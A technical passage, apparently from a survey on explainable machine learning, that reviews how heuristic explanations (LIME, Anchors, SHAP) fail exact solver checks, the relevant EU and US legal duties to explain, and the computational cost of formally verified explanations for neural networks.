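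Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg state that, for any case on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. Their proof assumes that d is at least five.

| Dimensions | Most data a ball can hold if its rule is wrong for less than a sixth |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
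| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion |
| 50 | 1 in 2.4 × 10²³ |

The spheres are so close together that each point on the middle one can be paired with a point of the opposite class almost touching it. A flat surface rarely passes between the two points in a pair. In the proof, the rule classifies both points correctly in at most a third of the pairs, so it is wrong for at least a third of the paired points. The paired points make up at least half of the data in the ball, so the rule is wrong for at least one sixth of that data. In a tiny ball, the spheres are almost flat and a flat surface can pass between them, but such a ball contains almost no data.

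The published proof applies an inequality about the size of spherical caps in the wrong direction, so in 20 dimensions it covers only balls that hold more than about 1 percent of the data. The stated result still seems correct, since a flat surface can't separate the spheres across much smaller balls either. A more serious limitation is that the example is contrived. In 20 dimensions, the proof puts the middle and outer spheres less than a millionth of a radius apart, and real classes may be much easier to separate.

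### Where an audit can succeed

Auditing works best for rules that cover many cases, which are most common in tables with few features. The Anchors rule for the pit viper matches one in sixteen of the animal classifier's possible inputs. If an auditor drew 1,000 inputs evenly from the feature space, about 62 would match the rule, and the model would give about 53 of those a class other than "reptile". The valid six-condition reason covers only one input in 192, so about five of the 1,000 would match it. The model would classify all five as reptiles, but so few cases are weak evidence for a rule.

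Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for some tables. Explanations for images are harder to check. Anchors measures an image rule's coverage on composites of two pictures, and almost no natural photograph falls inside the region the rule covers. People tend to judge LIME's image explanations by looking at them, which tests plausibility rather than accuracy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users can't audit explanations of typical high-dimensional models. But they didn't measure the locality of any method on real data, so it is unclear how many explanations in current use can't be checked.

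They recommend a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps including the model's parameters or training data. Even permission to submit chosen inputs would help a great deal, because the auditor could draw cases from inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. A few thousand queries would estimate the local loss equally well whether the region held a tenth of the data or a billionth, although the query limit described in the previous section would still apply to proving validity. With the full model, the auditor could use a solver to look for exceptions.

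An auditor with access to the model also needs a sound test to check an explanation. Ralinirina and colleagues had full access to their malnutrition models when they measured the fidelity of SHAP and LIME. They replaced the highest-ranked features with average values and scored fidelity as 1 minus the relative change in the output. A score near 1 therefore means that replacing the features barely changed the output, but they interpreted it as a sign that those features mattered. LIME's top three features for the neural network scored 0.984, a change of under 2 percent. Replacing 82 of the 83 features changed the output by about 27 percent.

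Regulators may also want to use explanations to examine the model itself. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so an auditor who can't verify the explanations can't count on this reduction.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies to decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force delays the obligations for many of these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general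 starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. The right may therefore already apply, but its status until December 2027 is uncertain because it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, which is in the delayed part.

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The explanation should show which of her data the assessment used and how far different data would have changed the result.

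Telling a customer how different data would have changed the result is close to giving a contrastive reason, and a single query could confirm or refute a specific claim of this kind. The customer can't make that query. The credit assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, argued that its method was a trade secret, but CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, explains that business secrecy does not prevent disclosure to the authority or court, which must weigh the competing interests. A court or authority might therefore get the fuller access that the customer lacks and be able to make the query.

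In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders not to use complex models if they couldn't then give specific and accurate reasons. In an endnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

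The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The legal duty remains, and the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, still requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes that took effect in July 2026 concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

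The commentary also requires a limited kind of completeness, in that lenders using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A lender that listed the features with the largest SHAP scores in its notices could break both requirements, because an irrelevant feature can have the largest score and a relevant one can score zero.

Applicants would struggle to detect this. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. One example it gives is "age of automobile", which specifies neither a region nor a rule. Another applicant with an equally old car might get a loan without contradicting that reason, so applicants would learn very little by pooling their notices.

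Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Customers can check this data, and can recognise a wrong income figure more easily than the bank can, but correct data don't show that the bank's explanation of the refusal is accurate.

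### Closed language models

Users of a closed language model can't see inside it either, but unlike loan applicants they can choose their own queries. They can produce an explanation, for example by deleting sentences from the prompt as Chlenski and colleagues did, and then check it themselves. If the interface returns only text, they can see whether a deletion changed the answer, but not how close it came to doing so.

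Suppose a prompt has ten sentences and the model answers "yes". Deleting each sentence in turn takes ten queries and finds every sentence whose removal alone changes the answer. It misses pairs in which either sentence is enough to keep the answer "yes", just as changing one feature at a time missed the pit viper's tail and venom.

A user might conclude that three of a prompt's ten sentences guarantee the answer, whichever of the other seven are present. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the user can prove this by trying all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the other seven. If the answers vary at random, the user has to repeat each query and gets only a statistical result. With a prompt of forty sentences, the same check would take about 137 billion queries. The version of Anchors that Yu and colleagues built for language models needs far fewer queries, but it can't prove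 the claim.

Even the full check covers only shortened versions of one prompt. The model might change its answer if the user reworded a sentence or added a new one. Other people's conversations can't help, because hardly anyone else will have sent a version of the same ten sentences, so the explanation's local mass among real prompts is close to zero. If the provider replaces the model behind the interface, the user will have to run all 128 queries again.

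## How often heuristic explanations fail an exact check

Since 2019, researchers with access to whole models have used solvers to check thousands of heuristic explanations. On most datasets the majority failed, though many failed only because of inputs that probably never occur.

### Boosted trees on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the first large test in 2019, on five datasets covering incomes, loans made through the website Lending Club, re-arrests of released prisoners, reoffending (the COMPAS data) and German credit ratings. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the first three to show the advantages of Anchors over LIME. For each dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted tree model with 50 trees per class and a depth of three on 80 percent of the data. Larger models were not much more accurate. They then explained every distinct instance with LIME and Anchors, and used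 a solver to check each explanation. Ignatiev added results for SHAP in 2020.

The table gives the percentages of incorrect, redundant and correct explanations for each method, in that order. Incorrect explanations have at least one exception somewhere in the feature space. Redundant ones are valid but contain unnecessary values, and correct ones are minimal sufficient reasons.

| Dataset | Instances | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
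|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| Loans | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
| Re-arrest | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| Reoffending | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

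Over all 15,467 instances, about 64 percent of the explanations from Anchors were incorrect, compared with 61 percent for LIME and 58 percent for SHAP. The rates varied widely between datasets. Anchors' explanations were incorrect for 3.0 percent of the loans and 99.7 percent of the German credit ratings.

The likely cause is the number of values needed to guarantee a prediction. After the solver repaired or reduced the anchors, the resulting reasons averaged 1.4 values for loans and 9.0 for German credit, while the original anchors averaged 1.3 and 2.2. A search that stops once a rule looks precise enough will often find a whole reason of one or two values, but rarely one of nine.

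These failures don't violate Anchors' own guarantee, which allows some exceptions. The solver also counts a rule as incorrect whether it has one exception in a billion inputs or is wrong half the time, so its verdict doesn't show how often a rule fails.

### Turning scores into sets

LIME and SHAP produce scores, so the researchers had to convert the scores into sets of features before a solver could check them. For LIME, they took as many of the top features as a minimal sufficient reason contained. This used information that an ordinary user wouldn't have, but it also left no room for error, because one wrong feature usually makes a set of that size insufficient. LIME's top features can also include some that count against the prediction, and these take up places in the set.

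One of LIME's better results is on the income data, which has twelve features. A typical minimal sufficient reason there contains about four. There are 495 ways to choose four features from twelve, and LIME's choice was a minimal sufficient reason for 30.8 percent of instances. This suggests that its scores contain some information about which features fix a prediction, but a user who relied on them to identify a minimal sufficient reason would still be wrong most of the time.

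The SHAP figures are harder to interpret because Ignatiev's paper gives no rule for converting SHAP scores into sets of features. In a later test, reported in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) kept every feature whose score favoured the prediction. That is a natural way to read the scores, but it tends to produce long lists, which are more likely to be valid but less likely to be minimal.

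Under either conversion, a failure means only that the highlighted features aren't enough for the prediction, not that the scores themselves are wrong.

### How many exceptions a rule has

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured the size of the failures using a model counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a set of constraints. A rule's precision is the ratio of two such counts, with every input weighted equally.

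Counting exceptions is harder than finding one, so the researchers chose models that translate easily into logic. These were binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either 1 or −1. The networks had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the one that predicted re-arrests still translated into 290,000 constraints on 75,000 variables.

They ran Anchors on 300 instances from each of three datasets, with the usual threshold of 0.95. The table compares the average precision that Anchors estimated with the average precision calculated from the counts, both as Ignatiev reported them in 2020. An input is near the instance if the two differ in at most half of the features that the rule leaves free.

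| Dataset | Anchors' estimate | Count over all inputs | Count near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Re-arrest | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the income data, the model gave a different prediction for about a third of the inputs that matched a typical rule. Among matching inputs near the instance being explained, the share was about a fifth.

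The counts are approximate. The counter guaranteed only that each count would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with a probability of at least 80 percent. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so it could be wrong by a factor of 3.24, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a true precision of 0.99 for the income rules. The case against Anchors therefore depends on the counter's usual error, which earlier tests had put at 3.7 percent. If both counts were off by that much in opposite directions, the precision of 0.67 would rise only to 0.72.

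A more important problem is that the two precision figures use different distributions. Anchors draws the free features from rows of real data, while the counter weights every combination equally, so both figures could be right. Narodytska and colleagues conclude that some of Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of poor sampling from the effect of changing the distribution.

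A user could find such a gap with a few uniformly random queries. If a third of the matching combinations are exceptions, ten queries have a 98 percent chance of including at least one.

### Exceptions that cannot occur

Defenders of heuristic explanations can object that many of these exceptions are inputs that don't occur in reality. For example, in the animal classifier, the Anchors rule for the pit viper fixes only two of the features that the model tests, milk and fins. With those two fixed, the model's five other tests have 32 possible combinations of answers, and the model returns "reptile" for only three of them. But at least 18 of the 32 describe no known animal, because they combine feathers with six legs, feathers with venom, feathers with no backbone, or six legs with a backbone.

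The objection doesn't save this particular rule, because real animals such as the toad and the hen are also exceptions to it.

Impossible animals do make the valid explanation longer, though. It has six values, but four are enough for real animals: a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The other two, no feathers and no milk, only exclude legless birds and mammals without legs, fins or flippers, which don't exist.

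Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, state the restricted version of a sufficient reason formally. In the notation used earlier, a set of features X is sufficient among the inputs that count if

∀x ∈ F: [ xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and π(x) = 1 ] → κ(x) = c

where π(x) is 1 if x is an input that counts and 0 otherwise. Setting π to 1 everywhere gives back the ordinary definition. Their example is a classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones. A few pixels may guarantee "zero" for every real digit but fail over the whole feature space, because the free pixels could also form part of a picture of a cat.

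However, someone has to supply π, and Amir and colleagues point out that telling realistic images from all other images may be much harder than telling zeros from ones. If π is poor, an explanation that relies on it may leave out exceptions that do occur.

### A second check, with background constraints

Yu and colleagues obtained their constraints by searching the data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the person is a husband, then he is married". They left out the column that the model was meant to predict. When the solver checked an explanation, it accepted only counterexamples that obeyed all of these rules.

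The experiments used 24 public datasets, which became 62 after the numerical features were divided into intervals in several ways. Three kinds of model were trained on each: decision lists (if-then rules that apply in order), boosted trees and binarised neural networks. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that were valid, first over the whole feature space and then under the constraints.

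| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

The objection about impossible inputs was largely right. For all three kinds of model, about two thirds of the anchors that had failed the first check passed the second. But 26 to 30 percent of anchors still had an exception that broke none of the rules, as did 39 to 69 percent of LIME's explanations and 5 to 8 percent of SHAP's. SHAP probably did better partly because the sign rule produces long lists. Most of the valid explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

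The constraints can make the second check too lenient, because they make the solver ignore some inputs that do occur. These rules fit the data they came from, but on new data each failed for a little under 1 percent of instances on average. With about 2,000 rules per dataset, a typical new instance might break around 18 of them. The check can also be too strict, because an input may obey every rule and still be impossible.

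An example from the paper shows how constraints can shorten an explanation. A decision list predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among the unmarried, it predicts a low income for men who are not husbands and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family. Over the whole feature space, the explanation for this prediction must include "separated", "male" and "outside a family". In the paper's six-row sample, the only man outside a family is separated. If we add the constraint that every man outside a family is separated, "male" and "outside a family" are enough.

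The shorter reason is easier to read, but it is wrong for a married man who lives apart from his wife, because he matches both conditions and the model predicts a high income for him. Six rows are far too few to find reliable constraints, but larger datasets can also lack rare cases.

Constraints make contrastive reasons longer. Over the whole feature space, changing the man's marital status to "married" is enough to change his prediction. The constraint rules out a married man with his current place in the family, so that value has to change too. On the income data, constraints shortened the smallest sufficient reasons for the boosted trees from an average of 5.0 values to 2.8, and lengthened the smallest contrastive reasons from 1.1 to 2.1.

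### Sampling only permitted inputs

Constraints can also improve the heuristic methods themselves. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, presents a version of LIME called CLIME. The user specifies which inputs are possible, and CLIME samples almost evenly from only those inputs, then fits LIME's usual linear formula. It then estimates the formula's fidelity, here the share of permitted inputs that the formula and the model put in the same class. Unless the fidelity is very low, the estimate comes with a tolerance and a confidence level that the user chooses. CLIME only needs to query the model, so it remains model-agnostic.

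One test used records of a bank's calls to its clients, with a model that predicted whether each client would open a term deposit. The constraints ruled out contradictions, such as a date of last contact for a client the bank had never contacted. Alone, they barely changed the average fidelity, which was 0.90 without them and 0.89 with them. When the researchers also limited the explanation to clients the bank had never contacted, fidelity rose to 0.98. For these clients, LIME often listed the time since the last contact among the five most important features, although it was the same for all of them, while CLIME never did.

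On the income data, fidelity was only 0.68 for men without a degree. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues also required no recorded capital gains or losses. Part of such an improvement comes from an easier test, because the second formula covers fewer people.

### Which inputs should count?

Inputs that look impossible matter because clerks mistype ages, sensors fail, and attackers send a model inputs that no honest user would. A model may also receive new kinds of cases after its training data have gone out of date. An explanation that holds only for inputs like the training data may fail in these situations, which matter most for safety.

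Constraints can also hide what a model does. Suppose a model approves every man, refuses every woman and ignores all other features. Over the whole feature space, the only minimal sufficient reason for approving a husband is that he is male. Under the constraint that all husbands are men, "he is a husband" is also a minimal sufficient reason. Someone who saw only that reason would not learn that the model discriminates by sex, and would think it uses a feature it ignores. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing features from their conditional distribution.

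Unrealistic inputs can mislead heuristic methods, and a dishonest model owner can exploit this. Shrotri and colleagues tested an attack in which the owner wraps a biased classifier in a second program that recognises unrealistic inputs. The wrapped model uses race to classify realistic inputs and an irrelevant feature to classify unrealistic ones. Most of LIME's altered copies are unrealistic, so on the re-arrest data LIME ranked the irrelevant feature as most important in all 200 explanations. When CLIME sampled only inputs that differed in at most two features from each of the instance's three nearest neighbours, it identified race in about 60 percent of cases.

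A set of values that guarantees the prediction for every input also guarantees it for every realistic input, so impossible inputs can only make an exact reason longer than necessary. In an average over many inputs, by contrast, the unrealistic ones can outweigh the rest. Sampling methods should therefore stay close to realistic inputs. An analyst using an exact method can safely start from the whole feature space, then add constraints one at a time to shorten the reason. Yu and colleagues identify which constraints an explanation depends on, so that the analyst can reject any that seem doubtful.

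Which inputs the check should cover depends on the use. A refused applicant would be better served by a reason that holds for all real applicants than by a longer one that also holds for people who could not exist. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe should cover every input the system could receive, including faulty ones.

### Checks on newer models

The early experiments used models that were small even for their time, but Anchors has done no better in more recent tests on larger neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, explained 100 images from each of three collections. Anchors found a sufficient set of pixels for 25 percent of the handwritten digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, which show everyday objects and animals. SIS, another heuristic method that looks for sufficient features,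 did so for 22, 6 and 0 percent, respectively.

This test required less than full validity because the free pixels could change only within a fixed distance of the original image, so the objection about impossible inputs is weaker here. Some of the failures may not be real, however. *FAME* (2026) notes that many verification programs calculate bounds on a network's output instead of its exact range, and that these bounds may be too loose to confirm a valid explanation. Bassan and colleagues used a program that can work with such bounds, so their figures for Anchors and SIS may be somewhat too low.

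Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, tested Anchors on networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. On three of four datasets, between 9 and 17 percent of the anchors passed the exact check. On the fourth, 52 percent passed, but Anchors finished within the ten-minute limit for only 4 percent of predictions. Networks trained to produce an explanation along with each prediction did better, with 41 to 81 percent of their explanations passing, depending on the dataset and settings.

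These researchers checked the explanations with uniformly random inputs instead of a solver, so they may have missed some exceptions. Random inputs also include impossible sequences of events. The self-explaining networks always kept the events in order, whereas an anchor fixed the order only if its conditions included it, so the comparison probably favours the networks.

Studies define "sufficient" differently. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three versions, all of which require the prediction to stay the same when the features outside the explanation change. In the first, those features take fixed baseline values. In the second, they vary at random. In the third, an adversary chooses their values to try to change the prediction. An explanation can pass the first two tests and fail the third, so failure rates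 are comparable only between studies that use the same version.

*Extending XReason* (2025) compares rankings of features instead of sets. On data about attacks on computer networks, it measures how closely the rankings from SHAP and LIME match those from a logic-based method. The average rank correlation was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. SHAP gave identical scores on two runs, so random variation doesn't explain its low correlation. More likely, SHAP and the logic-based method measure different things.

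*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) repeats the criticism that Anchors does not guarantee correctness or minimality. The measured failure rates come from tabular data, small images and event logs. Bassan and Elboher's group acknowledge that verification programs still struggle with state-of-the-art networks, so there is no good basis for applying these rates to large language models.

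## What exact explanations cost and where they fall short

Analysts who have the whole model can use a solver to build explanations as well as to check them. The solver finds a minimal sufficient reason, which is a list of the instance's values that guarantees the prediction and includes no unnecessary values. The computing time needed rises steeply with the size of the model. For large neural networks, researchers have so far had to settle for explanations that are valid but may be longer than necessary.

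### Dropping values one at a time

The standard method is a deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to boosted trees.

1. Translate the model into constraints.
2. Start with a list of all the instance's values.
3. Choose a value and ask the solver for an input that matches the rest of the list but gets a different class.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, drop the value. If it finds one, keep the value.
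5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every value has had one test.

The constraints for boosted trees use a true/false variable for each yes/no feature and a numeric variable for each tree's output and each class's score. Every path through a tree becomes an if-then constraint, and each score must equal the sum of its trees' outputs. A feature with several values, such as the number of legs, gets one true/false variable per value and a constraint that exactly one of them is true. A numerical feature gets one variable for each threshold in the trees.

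For the pit viper, the algorithm calls the solver 16 times. It follows the order of the Zoo data, starting with "no hair", which it drops because no tree tests for hair. It keeps "no feathers" because the solver finds that the same snake with feathers would be classified as a bird. By the time it reaches venom, it has kept three values and dropped seven. The tail is still fixed at this point and holds amphibian's score down to −0.0547, so reptile wins even without venom, and the algorithm drops venom. It then keeps "no fins" and "no legs". When it tests the tail, the solver can vary venom too, and it finds that an animal with neither venom nor a tail could be classified as an amphibian. The algorithm therefore keeps the tail, and the result is the six-value reason that contains it.

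Testing the tail before the venom would give the other reason, with venom in place of the tail.

One pass is enough. If the solver finds an exception when testing a value, that input still matches the list after the algorithm drops more values, so the value would fail the test again.

### How hard each task is

Deletion needs one check per feature, so its running time depends mainly on how hard each check is. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A task is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Solvers often handle NP-hard tasks well in practice, but none is known to be fast in every case.

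For a decision tree, a check is fast. A program tests whether the path to each leaf with a different class contradicts the list. If every such path does, the list is a sufficient reason. Each check on a monotone model takes only two queries. In tree ensembles and neural networks, many trees or neurons act together, and looking for an exception is NP-hard.

| Model | Checking a reason | Finding a minimal reason | Finding a smallest reason |
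|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Monotone model | fast | fast | can take a huge number of queries |
| Tree ensemble | hard | one hard check per feature | harder still |
| Neural network | hard | one hard check per feature | harder still |

A smallest reason is harder to find than a minimal one because a program may have to search through sets of features and check each set against all the inputs that match it. Complexity theorists place this task one level above NP. Even if a solver answered every check instantly, the number of checks could grow exponentially with the number of features.

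*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats all these tasks as versions of one problem, which is to find a small set of features S whose value v(S) reaches a threshold δ. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the precision of S as a rule, and δ is 1. Lowering δ to 0.95 allows some exceptions, as Anchors does, and often a shorter explanation. But it makes the search harder, because adding a condition to a rule can lower its precision.

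The earlier model with 21 binary features returns 0 if feature 1 is 0 or exactly one of the other features is 0, and the instance has every feature equal to 1. The rule "feature 1 is 1" has a precision above 99.99 percent. But deletion starts from all 21 values, and dropping any one of them lowers the precision to 50 percent, because one of the two matching inputs then gets the other class. With a threshold of 95 percent, the algorithm can't drop anything and returns all 21 values, even though the one-feature rule meets the threshold.

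Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal reason that allows exceptions is NP-hard even for decision trees, where one that allows none can be found quickly. For tree ensembles and neural networks, even calculating a reason's precision requires counting its exceptions, which is generally harder than finding a single exception.

Restricting the explanation to realistic inputs doesn't necessarily reduce the work. If a second neural network determines which inputs are realistic, the solver has to handle both models, so even checking an explanation of a simple decision tree becomes hard. If "realistic" means the rows of a recorded dataset, checking is easy because a program can go through the rows, and finding a minimal reason without exceptions is easy too. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimal reason with exceptions is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.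 They also prove that, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a reason within any fixed factor of the smallest one, even if the dataset has a single row.

The positive results concern global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour on average. A global reason is a set of features that, when held fixed, preserves the prediction with probability at least δ, averaged over all instances. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so deleting features one at a time again finds a minimal reason. When the average is taken over a recorded dataset, this procedure is fast for any model. However, the guarantee can be almost uninformative. If a column such as an account number has a different value in every row, that column alone is a global reason, because its value identifies the row. A global reason also doesn't explain why a particular application was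 rejected.

### Boosted trees and small networks

Computing an exact explanation often takes far less time than in the worst case. In the 2019 tests on boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues found run times generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors. On the German credit data, a repair took 8.26 seconds, and the repaired reasons averaged nine values. These reasons are minimal and hold over the whole feature space.

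Neural networks are harder. Most of those in this research use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. The constraints include a yes/no variable for each neuron that records whether its sum is positive. A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of these values, and in the worst case the solver has to examine an enormous number of them.

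*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids many solver calls by doing interval arithmetic first. One of its examples is a network small enough to follow by hand, with inputs x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. Two ReLU neurons compute a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The score for class A is a + b, and the score for class B is a − b.

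Suppose x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.2. To test whether x₂ matters, we let it vary from 0.2 to 0.5. Then a lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and b between 0.2 and 0.5. Class A always scores higher, because it scores at least 1.1 and class B at most 1.0, so x₂ can be dropped without calling the solver.

If x₁ is 0.6 instead, the same arithmetic gives at least 0.9 for class A and at most 1.0 for class B, which doesn't prove that class A wins. But x₂ still doesn't matter, because class A leads by 2b and b is at least 0.1. The interval arithmetic doesn't show this because it combines the lowest a with the highest a, although both scores use the same a. This kind of bound is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it can fail to prove true statements. An explainer that relied on it alone would return a valid reason that includes an unnecessary value.

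Gomes and colleagues let each feature take any value in its range and call the solver whenever the intervals are inconclusive, so their reasons are minimal. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, explaining 180 images of digits with 64 features each took 376 seconds in total, down from 3,505 with the solver alone. For a network with six layers of eight neurons, explaining 20 larger images of 784 pixels took 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image, down from 9,171. For many of the smallest networks, the extra arithmetic took more time than it saved. All of these networks are tiny, with fewer than 100 neurons in their layers.

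### Larger neural networks

To explain predictions of larger networks, researchers usually let each free pixel change only slightly from its original value, rather than take any value. This gives the solver a much smaller region to search, but the explanation then guarantees the prediction only for close variants of the image.

VeriX+, a 2024 program that *FAME* treats as the state of the art, also saves calls by testing pixels in batches. It checks whether half of the remaining pixels can all vary at once, and splits that half only if they cannot.

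Pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, just as the pit viper can lose its tail or its venom but not both. For each rival class, *FAME* calculates a guaranteed lead for the predicted class and the most that each pixel could reduce that lead. Pixels can vary together if the sum of their maximum reductions stays within the lead over every rival.

In one example, the predicted class leads two rivals by 10 and 20 points. Changing three features could reduce the first lead by 2, 7 and 3 points respectively, and the second by 8, 4 and 3. The program first removes the third feature from the explanation, because its worst-case reduction is the smallest as a share of the lead. It then removes the first feature, bringing the total possible reductions to 5 and 11 points. Removing the second as well could reduce the first lead by 12 points, more than the 10 available,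 so that feature stays in the explanation.

After freeing a batch, the program has fewer undecided pixels. It then recalculates the bounds over a smaller region, where they are tighter, and tries again. On a traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers, this method's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, while those from VeriX+ averaged 338 features and took 185 seconds. A minimal explanation isn't necessarily the smallest one, so the VeriX+ explanations could be minimal and still be longer than the new method's, which were not proved minimal. On another traffic-sign network, the new method's explanations were longer, averaging 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+.

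The largest test used a residual network, a common design for image models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory on it. The new method freed an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so its explanations kept more than three quarters of the image. *FAME* also reports an average of 476 pixels freed by the repeated batches alone, which took about 32 minutes per image. The two averages presumably cover different images, since the last stage can only free more pixels. These explanations are sound, but nobody knows how many of their pixels are unnecessary.

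*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that reuses work between checks. After each check, it saves the altered image that came closest to changing the class. When it frees another pixel, it starts from that image and varies only the new pixel, which often finds an exception at once. With this and other optimizations, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as the batch search of VeriX+ on small networks.

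On larger networks, many checks time out. The usual response is to keep the pixel in the explanation, which is safe but hides the difference between pixels that matter and pixels whose checks timed out. FaVeX can report three groups: pixels proved safe to free, pixels whose release led to an altered image that the network classifies differently, and unknowns. Later checks let the unknown pixels vary, which makes such images much easier to find. But an image found this way may depend on a change to an unknown pixel, so it doesn't prove that the explanation needs the newly freed pixel.

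| Method | Data | Neurons | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels kept | Time per image | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | digits | 20 | 5% | 280 of 784 | 14 s | yes |
| FAME | digits | 20 | 5% | 225 of 784 | 9 s | not proved |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | digits | 20 | 5% | 224 of 784 | 14 s | yes |
| FaVeX | digits | 100 | 20% | 83 of 784 | 48 s | yes, if no check times out |
| FaVeX | digits | 25,000 | 25% | 255 of 784 | 10 min | no |
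| FaVeX | digits | 230,000 | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 min | no |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 min | no |

The rows can't be compared directly because the hardware and networks differ, and the last two rows are averages over only three images each. On the CIFAR-10 images, 467 of the 733 pixels came with an exception and 266 were unknown. With the usual approach, explaining the same network took seven hours per image and produced no exceptions. The two largest networks had been trained to be easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

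### Proven bounds on Shapley values

Exact Shapley values have a similar cost problem, because the formula covers every set of features. The method of Boetius and colleagues puts many sets into one group and calculates limits on how much a feature could change the output within it. If the limits are too wide, the method splits the group into the sets that contain some other feature and the sets that don't. A group whose sets agree about s features, and contain r of them, has a total weight of

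1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s, r) ]

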